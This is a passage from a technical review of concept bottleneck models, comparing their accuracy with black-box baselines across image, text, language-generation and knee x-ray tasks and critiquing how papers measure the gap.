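| Perception Encoder | 96.6 | 95.8 (0.7) | 93.6 (3.0) | 93.8 (2.7) | 96.1 (0.4) |

The researchers conclude that the backbone matters more than the vision-language model. This is true of accuracy, but the vision-language model has the larger effect on the gap. With the Franca backbone, the gap is 0.4 points with CLIP and 5.7 with SAIL, while changing the backbone for a given vision-language model never moves the gap by more than three points.

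SAIL produces the largest gaps, but it also best separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones in the entropy test. CLIP and SigLIP bottlenecks come closest to the probe, and their small gaps may depend little on what the concepts mean. The random-string experiment used SAIL, so repeating it with the other three models would help settle this.

A second comparison is between CBM-Suite and two earlier methods, LaBo and the label-free model from Oikarinen and colleagues. LaBo uses CLIP to score images against descriptions written by a language model.

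| Method | CUB (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Places365 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 81.0 | 86.8 | – | 84.0 |
| Label-free | 74.3 | 65.1 | 43.7 | 72.0 |
| CBM-Suite | 86.7 | 92.5 | 54.6 | 81.6 |

The figures for the two earlier methods come from their own papers, which used other backbones. CBM-Suite uses its best combination of backbone and vision-language model for each dataset. For CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet, that backbone is Perception Encoder, which is much stronger than the ResNets used for the label-free results. For CUB, the main text names ResNet-18, but the supplement implies Perception Encoder. The supplement is more plausible, because 86.7% would be ten points above the accuracy of the fully trained ResNet-18 in the label-free comparison.

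On Places365, CBM-Suite is less accurate than the label-free model when both use a ResNet-50 backbone, at 35.4% against 43.7%. Its apparent 11-point lead was measured with a different backbone. The same-backbone comparison is fairer but still uneven, because the label-free model has a linear concept layer and may owe part of its accuracy to ignoring the concepts. The two models also learned their concept scores from different vision-language models.

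A method's accuracy can depend heavily on its setting. When Zhao and colleagues ran LaBo on CLIP's ResNet-50, it reached 66.8% on CUB, 68.1% on CIFAR-100 and 72.1% on ImageNet, 12 to 19 points below its figures in the table.

They ran nine bottleneck methods and a linear probe on eleven datasets, using that backbone and the same data splits throughout. The probe averaged 76.3% accuracy. The weakest bottleneck method averaged 5.7 points below the probe, and the strongest, their own, averaged 2.2 points above it. On CUB, their method reached 70.1% and the probe 67.4%.

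The method as described has a linear concept layer followed by a linear label predictor, so it can't express anything that a probe can't. If the bottleneck beats the probe, its advantage must come from training. Perhaps the concept labels guide it towards weights that generalise better, or the probe needed different regularisation.

### Random concepts and a cap on their number

A random concept layer provides a lower reference point to set beside the black box. If it does nearly as well as the named concepts, a small accuracy gap says little about them. Srivastava and colleagues suggest comparing the two under a limit on how many concepts each class may use. Their number of effective concepts, NEC, is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the last layer:

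$$\text{NEC} = \frac{N}{C},$$

where N is the number of nonzero weights in that layer and C the number of classes. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5, on the grounds that a person can check five concepts. The limit applies to each class's score. Choosing among 200 species still involves up to 1,000 weights, although only about five of them explain the score of the winner.

The paper's own model, VLG-CBM, learns concepts that an object detector located in the training images. The table compares it with the label-free method and a random layer, all at an NEC of 5.

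| Dataset and backbone | Random layer (%) | Label-free (%) | VLG-CBM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP's ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| CUB, CLIP's ResNet-50 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

Srivastava and colleagues take the low accuracy of random layers at an NEC of 5 as evidence that the cap controls leakage. The last row is an exception, because there five random mixtures per species of features from a ResNet-18 that had already learned to tell these 200 species apart gave 68.9%, 15 points more than the label-free concepts. VLG-CBM is less than a point behind the dense ResNet-18 baseline of 76.7%, but only seven points ahead of random weights. With the CLIP backbone, which wasn't trained specifically on these birds, it beats random weights by 35 points. A cap is therefore much more informative when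 the backbone hasn't already learned the task.

Listing a model's five most important concepts does not replace training it with only five, because the concepts left off the list can still affect its predictions. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species in existing CUB models. This changed the prediction for 49% of the photographs with the label-free model and 81% with LaBo, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the five-concept limit.

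Some later studies adopt the cap and others object to it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a generalised version to control both leakage and the length of explanations. Zhao and colleagues object that NEC requires changes to training, and propose a score that can be computed afterwards:

$$\text{CEA} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{(\log_b m)^{0.25}}, \qquad b = \lceil \log_2 C \rceil.$$

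Here m is the number of concepts and b is the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that could distinguish the C classes. For 200 species, b is 8, so accuracy is divided by about 1.19 for a model with 64 concepts and by about 1.32 for one with 512. The penalty is mild and depends only on the number of concepts, so random strings would receive the same penalty as an equal number of wing colours.

### Machine-made concept labels and the choice of dataset

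Most of these methods use concept labels that no person has checked, so their papers often report task accuracy without a reliable measure of concept accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested LaBo, the label-free method and VLG-CBM on three datasets with expert annotations. Every model received the experts' list of concepts, so only the labelling differed. The machine-made labels could differ considerably from the experts'. The models often predicted the right answer from poor concepts, and task accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality.

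The labelling procedure can also bring class information into the concepts. For each training picture, VLG-CBM's detector searches only for the concepts listed for that picture's class. If "black wings" is listed for crows but not for blackbirds, the concept is marked absent for a blackbird even when its black wings are visible. Zhao and colleagues apply a similar rule. Unlike class-level annotations, these labels can vary between pictures of the same class, but a concept may still be marked absent only because the picture belongs to another class. Part of VLG-CBM's advantage over random weights could come from this class information.

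Expert annotations, where they exist, allow researchers to measure leakage more directly than with a cap. In a revised version of their study, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) object that the sparsity of the last layer depends on how researchers train it, which is separate from leakage. Their measure ignores the model's own last layer. They rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then train one new linear classifier on the annotated values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values. If the predicted values work better, they carry extra information about the label. The researchers repeat this as they add concepts to the list, and average the advantages to get a score between 0 and 1. The method can't be used on ImageNet or Places365 with invented concept lists, because nobody knows the true values.

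Only a few datasets have human concept labels, and Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed which of them researchers use. Of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020, 72 used CUB, 22 used Animals with Attributes 2, 21 used the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, and 15 used the skin-disease dataset SkinCon. They also checked the ten most popular datasets for four problems: noisy labels, missing labels, subjective concepts and no practical reason to correct the concepts. CUB has all four. Two skin-lesion datasets, Derm7pt and PH2, have only the problem of subjective concepts, but only ten papers used Derm7pt and four used PH2, which contains just 200 images.

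Researchers' impression of the accuracy gap therefore rests heavily on one dataset, and most work on that dataset keeps the class-level labels that make a bottleneck seem to lose almost no accuracy. On Skirzyński and colleagues' robot pictures, by contrast, the gap was 3.5 points with the correct concepts, and 14 to 16 points for the label-free method with three automatically produced concept sets.

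### Tuning, spread and units

Lowering λ, the weight on the concept loss, can shrink a joint bottleneck's gap, so the rule for choosing λ matters. Koh and colleagues chose the value with the highest task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high on the validation set. They gave no numerical threshold for "high", so another group could apply the same rule and choose a different λ. Havasi and colleagues' experiments on CUB showed that the choice can change accuracy by more than the gap itself.

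Small gaps also need a measure of spread, but papers use the ± sign differently. Koh and colleagues give two standard deviations over training runs, Marcou and colleagues give one, and Skirzyński and colleagues give the standard error of the mean over ten runs. A standard deviation of one point between runs would therefore be reported as ±2, ±1 and ±0.3, respectively.

The 2.4-point gap of Koh and colleagues is nearly five times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. The hard bottleneck of Marcou and colleagues was one point more accurate than their black box on CUB, but that is only about one standard deviation, with three runs of each model, so the result is compatible with no difference. Variation between runs also doesn't include the uncertainty from the limited number of test photographs. CUB has 5,794 of them, which gives an accuracy near 80% a standard error of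 about half a point.

Gaps in different units can't be compared directly. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues report the root mean square error (RMSE) of a severity grade from 0 to 3, which was 0.418 for the joint bottleneck and 0.441 for the black box. These figures don't show which model gives the right grade more often, because large mistakes count disproportionately in RMSE. Suppose one model is wrong by one grade on 20 of 100 x-rays, and another is wrong by two grades on 6. The first has the lower RMSE, 0.45 against 0.49, but it gives the right grade for only 80% of the x-rays, compared with 94% for the second.

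Debole and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy for evaluating concept predictions, because accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. But AUC measures only how well the scores rank the examples. A model can rank them perfectly and still give wrong yes-or-no answers if its threshold is badly placed, which matters for a hard bottleneck.

### What a fair comparison reports

- The accuracy of a dense black-box baseline with the same backbone, training images and image size, plus a fully fine-tuned network if the backbone is frozen.
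- The accuracy of the same bottleneck with an equally long list of random concepts.
- The number of concepts, the average number each class uses, and accuracy under a fixed cap.
- Who or what labelled the concepts, and whether the labeller knew the class.
- The values of λ tried, the rule for choosing among them, and the concept AUC of the chosen model.
- The number of training runs and the meaning of any ± sign.
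- Task accuracy alongside RMSE or AUC whenever the label is a class or a grade.

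## Number of classes, fine distinctions and errors that add up

Accuracy gaps differ between datasets even when the method, the backbone and the kind of baseline stay the same. One recent method is less than three points behind its baseline on a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, but more than 15 points behind on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The larger gap on ImageNet could be due to more classes for the concepts to separate, finer distinctions between classes, or concepts that fit the classes poorly.

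### How class vectors crowd together

In a hard bottleneck, each class has its own vector of yes-or-no values, and the label predictor picks the class whose vector best matches the predicted values. Since k concepts give 2^k possible vectors, separating C classes takes at least log₂ C concepts, rounded up. Ten classes need four concepts, ImageNet's 1,000 classes need ten, and a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs 16.

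A concept list of the minimum length leaves little room for mistakes, because a model can tolerate more mistakes when classes differ on more concepts. With eight concepts, at most 16 classes can all differ from one another on at least four concepts, and at most 128 on at least two. With 200 classes, some pairs must differ on only one concept, so a single mistake can turn one class's vector into the other's. Real lists are longer, but concepts such as "black wings" were not chosen to make species differ on many concepts, so similar species can still have almost the same vector.

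Suppose two gulls differ only in leg colour, while a gull and a cardinal differ on ten concepts. Suppose also that the model gets each concept wrong with probability e, independently of the others. It confuses two classes that differ on d concepts when more than half of those d values are wrong:

$$P(\text{confusion}) = \sum_{j>d/2} \binom{d}{j}\, e^{j}(1-e)^{d-j}.$$

If d is even, half of the probability of a tie is added.

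| Concepts on which the pair differs | Confusion at 3.4% concept error | Confusion at 20% concept error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 2% |

The same concept error reduces accuracy thousands of times more when distinguishing the two gulls than when distinguishing the gull from the cardinal. More classes also mean more similar classes to confuse. If a gull has four similar classes, each differing from it on a different concept, the chance that at least one of those four concepts is wrong is 13% at the lower error rate.

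Koh and colleagues measured a concept error of 3.4% for their independent bottleneck on CUB, which is an average of 3.8 mistakes per photograph over 112 concepts. If the mistakes were independent, only about 2% of photographs (0.966 to the power 112) would have none. Yet the model named 76% of the birds correctly, so its label predictor must often have been right despite mistakes, or the mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer photographs.

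If every pair of species differed on at least ten concepts and mistakes were independent, a model would confuse a bird with one of the 199 other species at most about 0.1% of the time, not 24%. Some pairs probably differ on fewer concepts, but the mistakes also cluster. Havasi and colleagues' soft independent model got all 112 concepts right for 48% of birds, which would be nearly impossible if mistakes were independent and about as frequent as in Koh and colleagues' model. As in the earlier lookup-table example, a network that mistakes one species for another tends to get many attributes wrong at once, so extra concepts provide little protection.

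Having many similar classes lowers a concept bottleneck model's accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily widen the accuracy gap, because an unconstrained network also confuses similar classes, such as gull species. The gap widens only if the concepts lose more of the information that distinguishes the classes than the unconstrained network's features do.

### The same methods on five image datasets

The most useful comparisons test one method on several datasets and measure each gap against a baseline with the same backbone. Zhao and colleagues did this for the label-free method and LaBo, using CLIP's ResNet-50. Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2025), in *DCBM*, ran the label-free method on a larger CLIP network, ViT-L/14, and compared it with their own method. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists results for post-hoc bottlenecks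 and LaBo on the same network.

DCBM gets its concepts from training images instead of a language model. A segmentation model cuts the images into regions, and a clustering algorithm groups similar regions, usually into 2,048 clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept, named after the closest common English word. An image's concept scores measure how far its CLIP features lie along the direction of each centre, and a sparse linear layer predicts the label from these scores.

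The table gives accuracy gaps in percentage points, with the number of classes in brackets. The original post-hoc and label-free models used different backbones for different datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10) | CIFAR-100 (100) | CUB (200) | Places365 (365) | ImageNet (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, original | 11.1 | 18.1 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Post-hoc, ViT-L/14 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 29.3 | – | – |
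| Label-free, original | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Label-free, CLIP's ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 | – | 5.1 |
| Label-free, ViT-L/14 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 | – |
| LaBo, CLIP's ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.5 |
| LaBo, ViT-L/14 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 | – | – |
| DCBM, ViT-L/14 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| PS-CBM (Zhao and colleagues' method), CLIP's ResNet-50 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | – | −1.4 |

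The label-free bottleneck's accuracy gap on CUB's 200 bird species grows from 2.4 points in the original results to 5.6 or 8.8 with general-purpose CLIP backbones. The original gap was no larger than the one for ten everyday categories, but the backbone used for CUB had already learned to identify those bird species, so its features were well suited to the task.

The post-hoc bottleneck's gap on CUB changes even more, from 2.4 to 29.3 points. The original used CUB's annotated bird attributes, whereas Zhong and colleagues describe a version whose concepts come from ConceptNet, a general-purpose database of everyday knowledge. Poorly fitting concepts may explain some of the difference, but much of the gap must come from how the models were trained or set up. The hybrid version was still 27.8 points behind the probe, although its extra path can in principle reproduce the probe exactly.

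Another of Zhong and colleagues' figures looks unreliable. They list the label-free method at 86.4% on CIFAR-10, which would put it 11.5 points below the probe. But the original paper reported the 86.4% for a smaller backbone, and Prasse and colleagues measured 97.2% with ViT-L/14.

The accuracy gap isn't consistently larger for scenes than for objects. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the original label-free method lost 4.9 points on the scenes in Places365 and 4.2 on the objects in ImageNet, even though Places365 has about a third as many classes. But that ResNet-50 had learned its features from ImageNet. With a CLIP backbone, DCBM lost more on ImageNet (6.0 points) than on Places365 (3.3).

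### Class count and the length of the concept list

DCBM is useful for testing the effect of class count because it used 2,048 concepts on all five datasets. Its gap in points rises from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, except for a small dip at Places365, where the probe is right only 55.4% of the time and there is less accuracy to lose. As a share of the probe's accuracy, the loss rises with each increase in class count, from 0.3% with ten classes to 2.4%, 4.6%, 6.0% and 7.2% with 1,000.

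Prasse and colleagues found another sign that larger tasks need more concepts. Doubling the number of clusters to 4,096 improved accuracy on ImageNet, while CIFAR-10 did better with only 256. Three of the five probe accuracies, including the one for ImageNet, come from earlier publications, which weakens the comparison. The training settings were also largely the same for every dataset, and a task with 1,000 classes may need different ones.

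Zhao and colleagues' experiments allow a broader check, with eleven datasets and one backbone. They also make it possible to estimate how many concepts each model used. Solving the formula for their CEA score, given earlier, for the number of concepts m gives

$$m = b^{(\text{accuracy}/\text{CEA})^4},$$

where b is again the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that could separate the classes. For the label-free method on ImageNet, this gives about 4,600 concepts, close to the 4,505 in the original label-free paper.

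| Dataset | Classes | Label-free concepts (estimate) | Label-free gap | LaBo gap | DCBM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 13 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 160 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Aerial scenes | 45 | 450 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Textures | 47 | 160 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Aircraft | 100 | 120 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1,100 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Dishes of food | 101 | 380 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
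| Human actions | 101 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Flowers | 102 | 220 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| CUB | 200 | 280 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,600 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 15.6 |

For DCBM, which again used 2,048 concepts for every dataset, the gap tends to grow with the logarithm of the class count. The correlation is 0.74, but it falls to about 0.5 without ImageNet. For the label-free method, the correlation is close to zero, mainly because the skin lesion dataset has the fewest classes and the largest gap. Without that dataset, the correlation is also about 0.5. Ten or eleven datasets are too few to say much about correlations of that size.

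Across the five datasets with 100 to 102 classes, the accuracy gap for label-free concept bottleneck models ranges from 1.0 to 6.3 points. Class count can't explain that range, but the length of the concept list might. The gap is 1.0 points on both CIFAR-100 and the human actions dataset, which each have a thousand or more concepts. It is between 3.0 and 6.3 points on the aircraft, food and flowers datasets, which each have fewer than 400.

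The lists are probably short because the method has a language model describe each class, then removes near-duplicate concepts. Descriptions of a hundred aircraft will keep mentioning wings, a tail and engines, so few distinct concepts remain. Fine distinctions then hurt accuracy because the list omits the details that separate one aircraft model from another. In the extreme case of skin lesions, the list has 13 concepts, far more than the three that seven classes require in theory, but accuracy is still 9.6 points lower.

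A long list of concepts can also narrow the gap even if the concepts don't fit the classes, as the experiments with random words showed. LaBo appears to have used about 10,000 concepts for CUB, far more than the 1,024 features that CLIP's ResNet-50 produces. Its gap was largest on the skin lesion dataset, where it had only about 350 concepts.

DN-CBM, a method that discovers 8,192 concepts automatically and names them afterwards, matched the probe's average accuracy on the eleven datasets. But in Zhao and colleagues' examples, the concepts it used to identify one bird included "Worcestershire" and "Alexa".

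Zhao and colleagues' own method offers more direct evidence that distance between classes matters. Classes can share concepts, but each can also have a limited number of exclusive ones. Accuracy rose sharply when the limit increased from zero to one and levelled off beyond two. One exclusive concept per class adds two to the distance between any pair of classes, since each has a concept that the other lacks. But an exclusive concept is marked present only for its own class during training, so the model can learn to use it as a label for that class.

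### Coarse and fine classes from one dataset

Aircraft and human actions differ in much more than how fine the classes are, so a cleaner comparison takes coarse and fine classes from the same dataset. *AnyBottle* includes two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The classes in Imagenette are easy to tell apart, such as chainsaws and golf balls, while those in Dogs-10 are all dog breeds. With the same backbone and method, the bottleneck matched its black-box teacher's accuracy on Imagenette and came within two points of it on Dogs-10. On each subset, it needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy.

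Fine distinctions therefore reduced accuracy little here, and AnyBottle even did slightly better than its teacher on 102 kinds of flower. This may be because of how it chooses concepts. It repeatedly looks for examples on which the bottleneck and the teacher disagree, and adds a concept that helps to explain the difference. On Imagenette, one such concept was a toothed chain, which improved the recognition of chainsaws. If telling ten dog breeds apart requires details of the muzzle or coat, the method can look for those details, as long as its pool of candidate concepts contains them.

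The number of classes is also a poor guide to how many concepts AnyBottle needs. The theoretical minimum for seven kinds of skin lesion is three concepts, but AnyBottle needed 135 to reach 90% of the bottleneck's final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. The teacher's errors on this difficult, unbalanced dataset probably increased the number.

Zhong and colleagues found a larger effect of fineness. Their model gives each concept its own learned query, which picks out the parts of the image most relevant to that concept. With one query per concept, the model was more accurate than a linear probe on all six datasets in this experiment. The researchers then made groups of concepts share queries, until there was one query for every hundred concepts.

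| Dataset | Accuracy with one query per concept (%) | Accuracy with one per hundred (%) | Gap to probe with shared queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.2 | 85.3 | 1.9 |
| Dishes of food | 97.4 | 95.0 | 1.8 |
| CUB | 89.1 | 73.5 | 12.0 |
| Textures | 84.8 | 65.3 | 16.6 |
| Skin conditions (40 classes) | 82.5 | 58.0 | 21.3 |

The model lost far more accuracy on 40 skin conditions than on the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. This may be partly because datasets with fewer classes have fewer concepts and so were left with fewer queries. But the model lost the least accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has the fewest classes. Plausibly, broad features of the image are enough to separate a truck from a frog, while telling similar skin conditions apart requires separate attention to several small details. Food is an exception, since dishes can also look alike but the model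 lost little accuracy on them.

The model outperforms the probe, but the model can use features from separate patches of the image, while the probe gets only a single summary of the whole image.

The most direct way to test the effect of class count would be to add classes while keeping the type of image the same. Zhong and colleagues did this with ImageNet subsets of 200 to 1,000 classes. Their model kept its lead over another concept model as classes were added, but they did not compare either model with a black box.

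### Text with only a few classes

Text classification offers another way to separate difficulty from class count. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built bottlenecks for four text-classification tasks with 2 to 14 classes. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, and a separate model scores how similar each training text is to each concept. The language model RoBERTa learns to predict these scores, and a sparse linear layer turns its predictions into a label. The black-box baseline is RoBERTa fine-tuned directly on the labels.

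| Dataset | Classes | Black-box accuracy (%) | Gap | Gap after concept correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 94.6 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 97.8 | 4.7 | −0.3 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 95.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 99.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

DBpedia, the task with the most classes, has the smallest gap, so a low class count doesn't guarantee a small loss. But DBpedia is also so easy that the black box is wrong on only 0.8% of texts. The bottleneck roughly doubles that to 1.7%, which is about the same relative increase as on AG News, while errors on Yelp triple.

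The last column depends on a step that Sun and colleagues call automatic concept correction. During training, this step sets a concept's target score to zero whenever ChatGPT suggested the concept for a different class from the text's. If a five-star review complains about prices, the target for "overpriced" becomes zero, because ChatGPT suggested that concept for negative reviews. The correction therefore adds information about the class label to the concept targets, much as class-level annotation does on CUB. It may also remove real scoring mistakes, but the accuracy it recovers is weak evidence that the concepts were sufficient.

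Human raters found the corrected concepts meaningful. They read the texts that activated each concept most strongly and gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 for how well the texts matched the concept's name. But a concept about prices that responds only to negative reviews could easily score well, because its strongest examples would be complaints about prices. The test doesn't show whether the concept misses the same complaint in a positive review.

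AnyBottle reports a gap of 0.2 points on AG News with about 94 concepts. Its accuracy is 90.4%, almost the same as the 90.1% of Sun and colleagues' uncorrected model, which has a gap of 5.0 points. AnyBottle's gap is smaller because its baseline is less accurate. Its teacher, a small network on top of a frozen language model, is about 4.5 points less accurate than the fine-tuned RoBERTa that Sun and colleagues used as their baseline. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify the role of a sentence in a medical abstract, AnyBottle again matched its teacher, at 76.0%.

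These results all come from a bottleneck near the end of the network. *Gated Concept Adapters*, published in November 2026, instead places concept layers at several depths, and also uses AG News to compare its model with Sun and colleagues' model. Its stated aim is to make text predictions easier to audit.

### Predicting the next token

Generating text is a much harder test, because the label is the next token and the model must choose a new one at every step. Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, using the class names of each dataset as concepts. For AG News, these were world, sport, business and technology, and scores for those four concepts can't determine the next word.

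The researchers therefore added a side channel of unnamed units. To stop the model from ignoring the concepts, they trained a classifier to recover the concepts from the side channel, while training the side channel to prevent this. This made the concepts much more useful for controlling the output. When the researchers turned on the concept for a DBpedia topic, the generated text matched the topic 76% of the time, compared with 21% without this training.

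The performance loss was measured using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token. A separate copy of Llama 3 scored the generated text, and lower perplexity means that the text was more predictable to that copy.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 12.5 | 18.3 |
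| DBpedia | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Sun and colleagues call the results similar because text lacking fluency can reach a perplexity of around 500. That supports the view that the text remains readable, but perplexity still rose on three of the four datasets and nearly doubled on Yelp. Repetitive text can also get a good (low) score because it is easy to predict. The measure doesn't directly show how well the concept model predicts real text.

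Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, has built a concept layer into a model from the start of training. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of only predicting the next one. Its concept layer has over 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones, which the model discovers during training. A residual carries whatever the concepts leave out. The score for each possible token y is the sum of three parts:

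$$\ell_y = \hat k^\top W_y + \hat u^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Here k̂ comes from the named concepts, û from the unnamed ones and ε from the residual, and W_y holds the output weights for token y. On average, the named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of these contributions, so this figure doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on the named concepts alone.

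Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, tests whether the performance penalty from adding a concept layer grows with scale. The team trained small models with and without the layer, using different amounts of computing power. For next-token models, the best achievable loss scaled as C^−0.060 without concepts and C^−0.070 with them, where C is computing power. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. Loss therefore fell faster in the models with concepts over the range tested, by an extra 2% to 4% for each tenfold increase in computing power.

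The team concludes that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty. The evidence counts against a growing penalty, but the offset refers to the exponents, not to a fixed difference in loss. The team acknowledges that the faster improvement may also be temporary. The concept layer accounts for about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models, compared with only 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as the rest of the network grows.

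The loss predicted for Steerling from the small models was 2.61, fairly close to the actual 2.72. Both figures are for models with concepts, so comparing them doesn't show how adding concepts affects loss. Guide Labs also compared Steerling with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Steerling's benchmark results were within about 10% of their average. That difference can't be attributed to concepts alone, because the models also differed in training data and computing power. Measuring the effect of concepts at this size would require an otherwise identical model without the concept layer.

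A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring how much a strict bottleneck reduces performance. The team removed the residual from a model with about one billion parameters, which forced every prediction through the named and unnamed concepts. Performance fell enough that they kept the residual in Steerling, even though the model without it still had roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts.

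## Clinical concepts in knee radiographs, skin images and chest X-rays

Most clinical tasks have only a few possible answers, so the number of classes explains little of the accuracy a bottleneck loses on them. The source of the label matters more. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by the same signs that bottleneck models use as concepts. Pathologists confirm melanoma by examining tissue under a microscope, and the signs on the skin only suggest what they will find. In large chest X-ray collections, software often extracts both the findings and the diagnosis from the radiologist's report.

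If the label follows from the concepts, the concept set is nearly complete, so any loss of accuracy must come mainly from errors in detecting them. But when a biopsy decides the label, the image may contain evidence that no named sign describes.

### Knee grades that follow from the signs

Radiologists rate knee arthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) using the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. *ClinNet* (2026), a paper on automatic grading, lists the signs used to assign the grade: narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs, hardening of the bone under the cartilage (sclerosis) and deformed bone. Koh and colleagues used ten such signs as concepts. Two describe joint space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and eight describe spurs and sclerosis at four sites.

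The 36,369 x-rays come from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), an American study that followed patients over several visits. Each x-ray has its own concept labels. The test set has 11,320 x-rays of 1,295 people from the same study who don't appear in the training data.

| Model | RMSE on a scale from 0 to 3 | Difference from the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 0.441 | – |
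| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | −0.006 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | −0.023 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | −0.023 |
| Black box that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | −0.016 |

A difference of about 0.02 is small in practice. If a model is never wrong by more than one grade, an RMSE of 0.441 means that it misgrades 19.4% of knees, and an RMSE of 0.418 means 17.5%. The sequential and joint bottlenecks therefore avoid the equivalent of two one-grade mistakes per hundred x-rays. This difference is about six times the standard deviation between training runs, so it isn't chance. The independent bottleneck's advantage of 0.006 is only half a standard deviation. The last row shows that a network without a bottleneck gets about two thirds of the improvement by learning the concepts as a side task.

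The independent model has a negligible advantage, but it provides the best evidence that the bottleneck loses no accuracy here, because joint models can leak information about severity on these x-rays. Margeloiu and colleagues showed this leakage in their single-concept experiments.

The same researchers also gave a predictor all ten true concepts. Its RMSE was 0.16, compared with 0.44 for the independent bottleneck. In squared error, which is easier to split into parts, that is about an eighth of the bottleneck's error. The signs nearly determine the grade, and most of the bottleneck's error comes from predicting them from the x-ray. Correcting two concepts lowered the error of Koh and colleagues' models from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

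The annotation procedure makes the signs look somewhat more complete than they are. OAI readers recorded spurs and sclerosis only for people who had a grade of at least 2 in one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues set these concepts to zero for everyone else. Most of the zeros are probably right, but they were inferred from the grades rather than recorded by a reader who looked for these signs. The researchers also merged grades 0 and 1 because the concepts couldn't distinguish them, so their scale stops at 3. According to *ClinNet*, readers disagree most about early disease, so the merger removed one of the hardest distinctions.

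They also dropped eight rare signs, such as cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The models had too few examples to learn them, and including them made the grades less accurate.

The bottleneck's largest advantage was that it needed fewer x-rays. With about a quarter of the training and validation x-rays, or roughly 6,300 of 25,000, the sequential model did as well as the black box did with all of them. But it needed more labels, because each x-ray comes with ten concept values and a grade. The 6,300 x-rays therefore carry about 69,000 labels, compared with 25,000 grades for the black box. The extra labeling makes sense when new patients are hard to recruit and a radiologist is already looking at the image, which is the case Koh and colleagues have in mind.

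### A knee model with few annotated signs

*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026), a more recent knee model, uses the right signs but detects them poorly. It trains separate networks to measure joint space, spurs and sclerosis, then turns the results into 50 numbers. An "audit" model predicts the grade from these numbers alone, as a bottleneck would, while a "deployed" model also receives features taken directly from the image. The dataset has 8,260 OAI x-rays, 1,656 of them for testing, and keeps all five grades.

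| Measure | Signs only | Signs and image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 54.0 | 66.4 | 12.4 |
| AUC | 0.805 | 0.902 | 0.097 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.214 |

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises each disagreement by the square of the number of grades between the two ratings. Its maximum is 1, and guessing gives 0.

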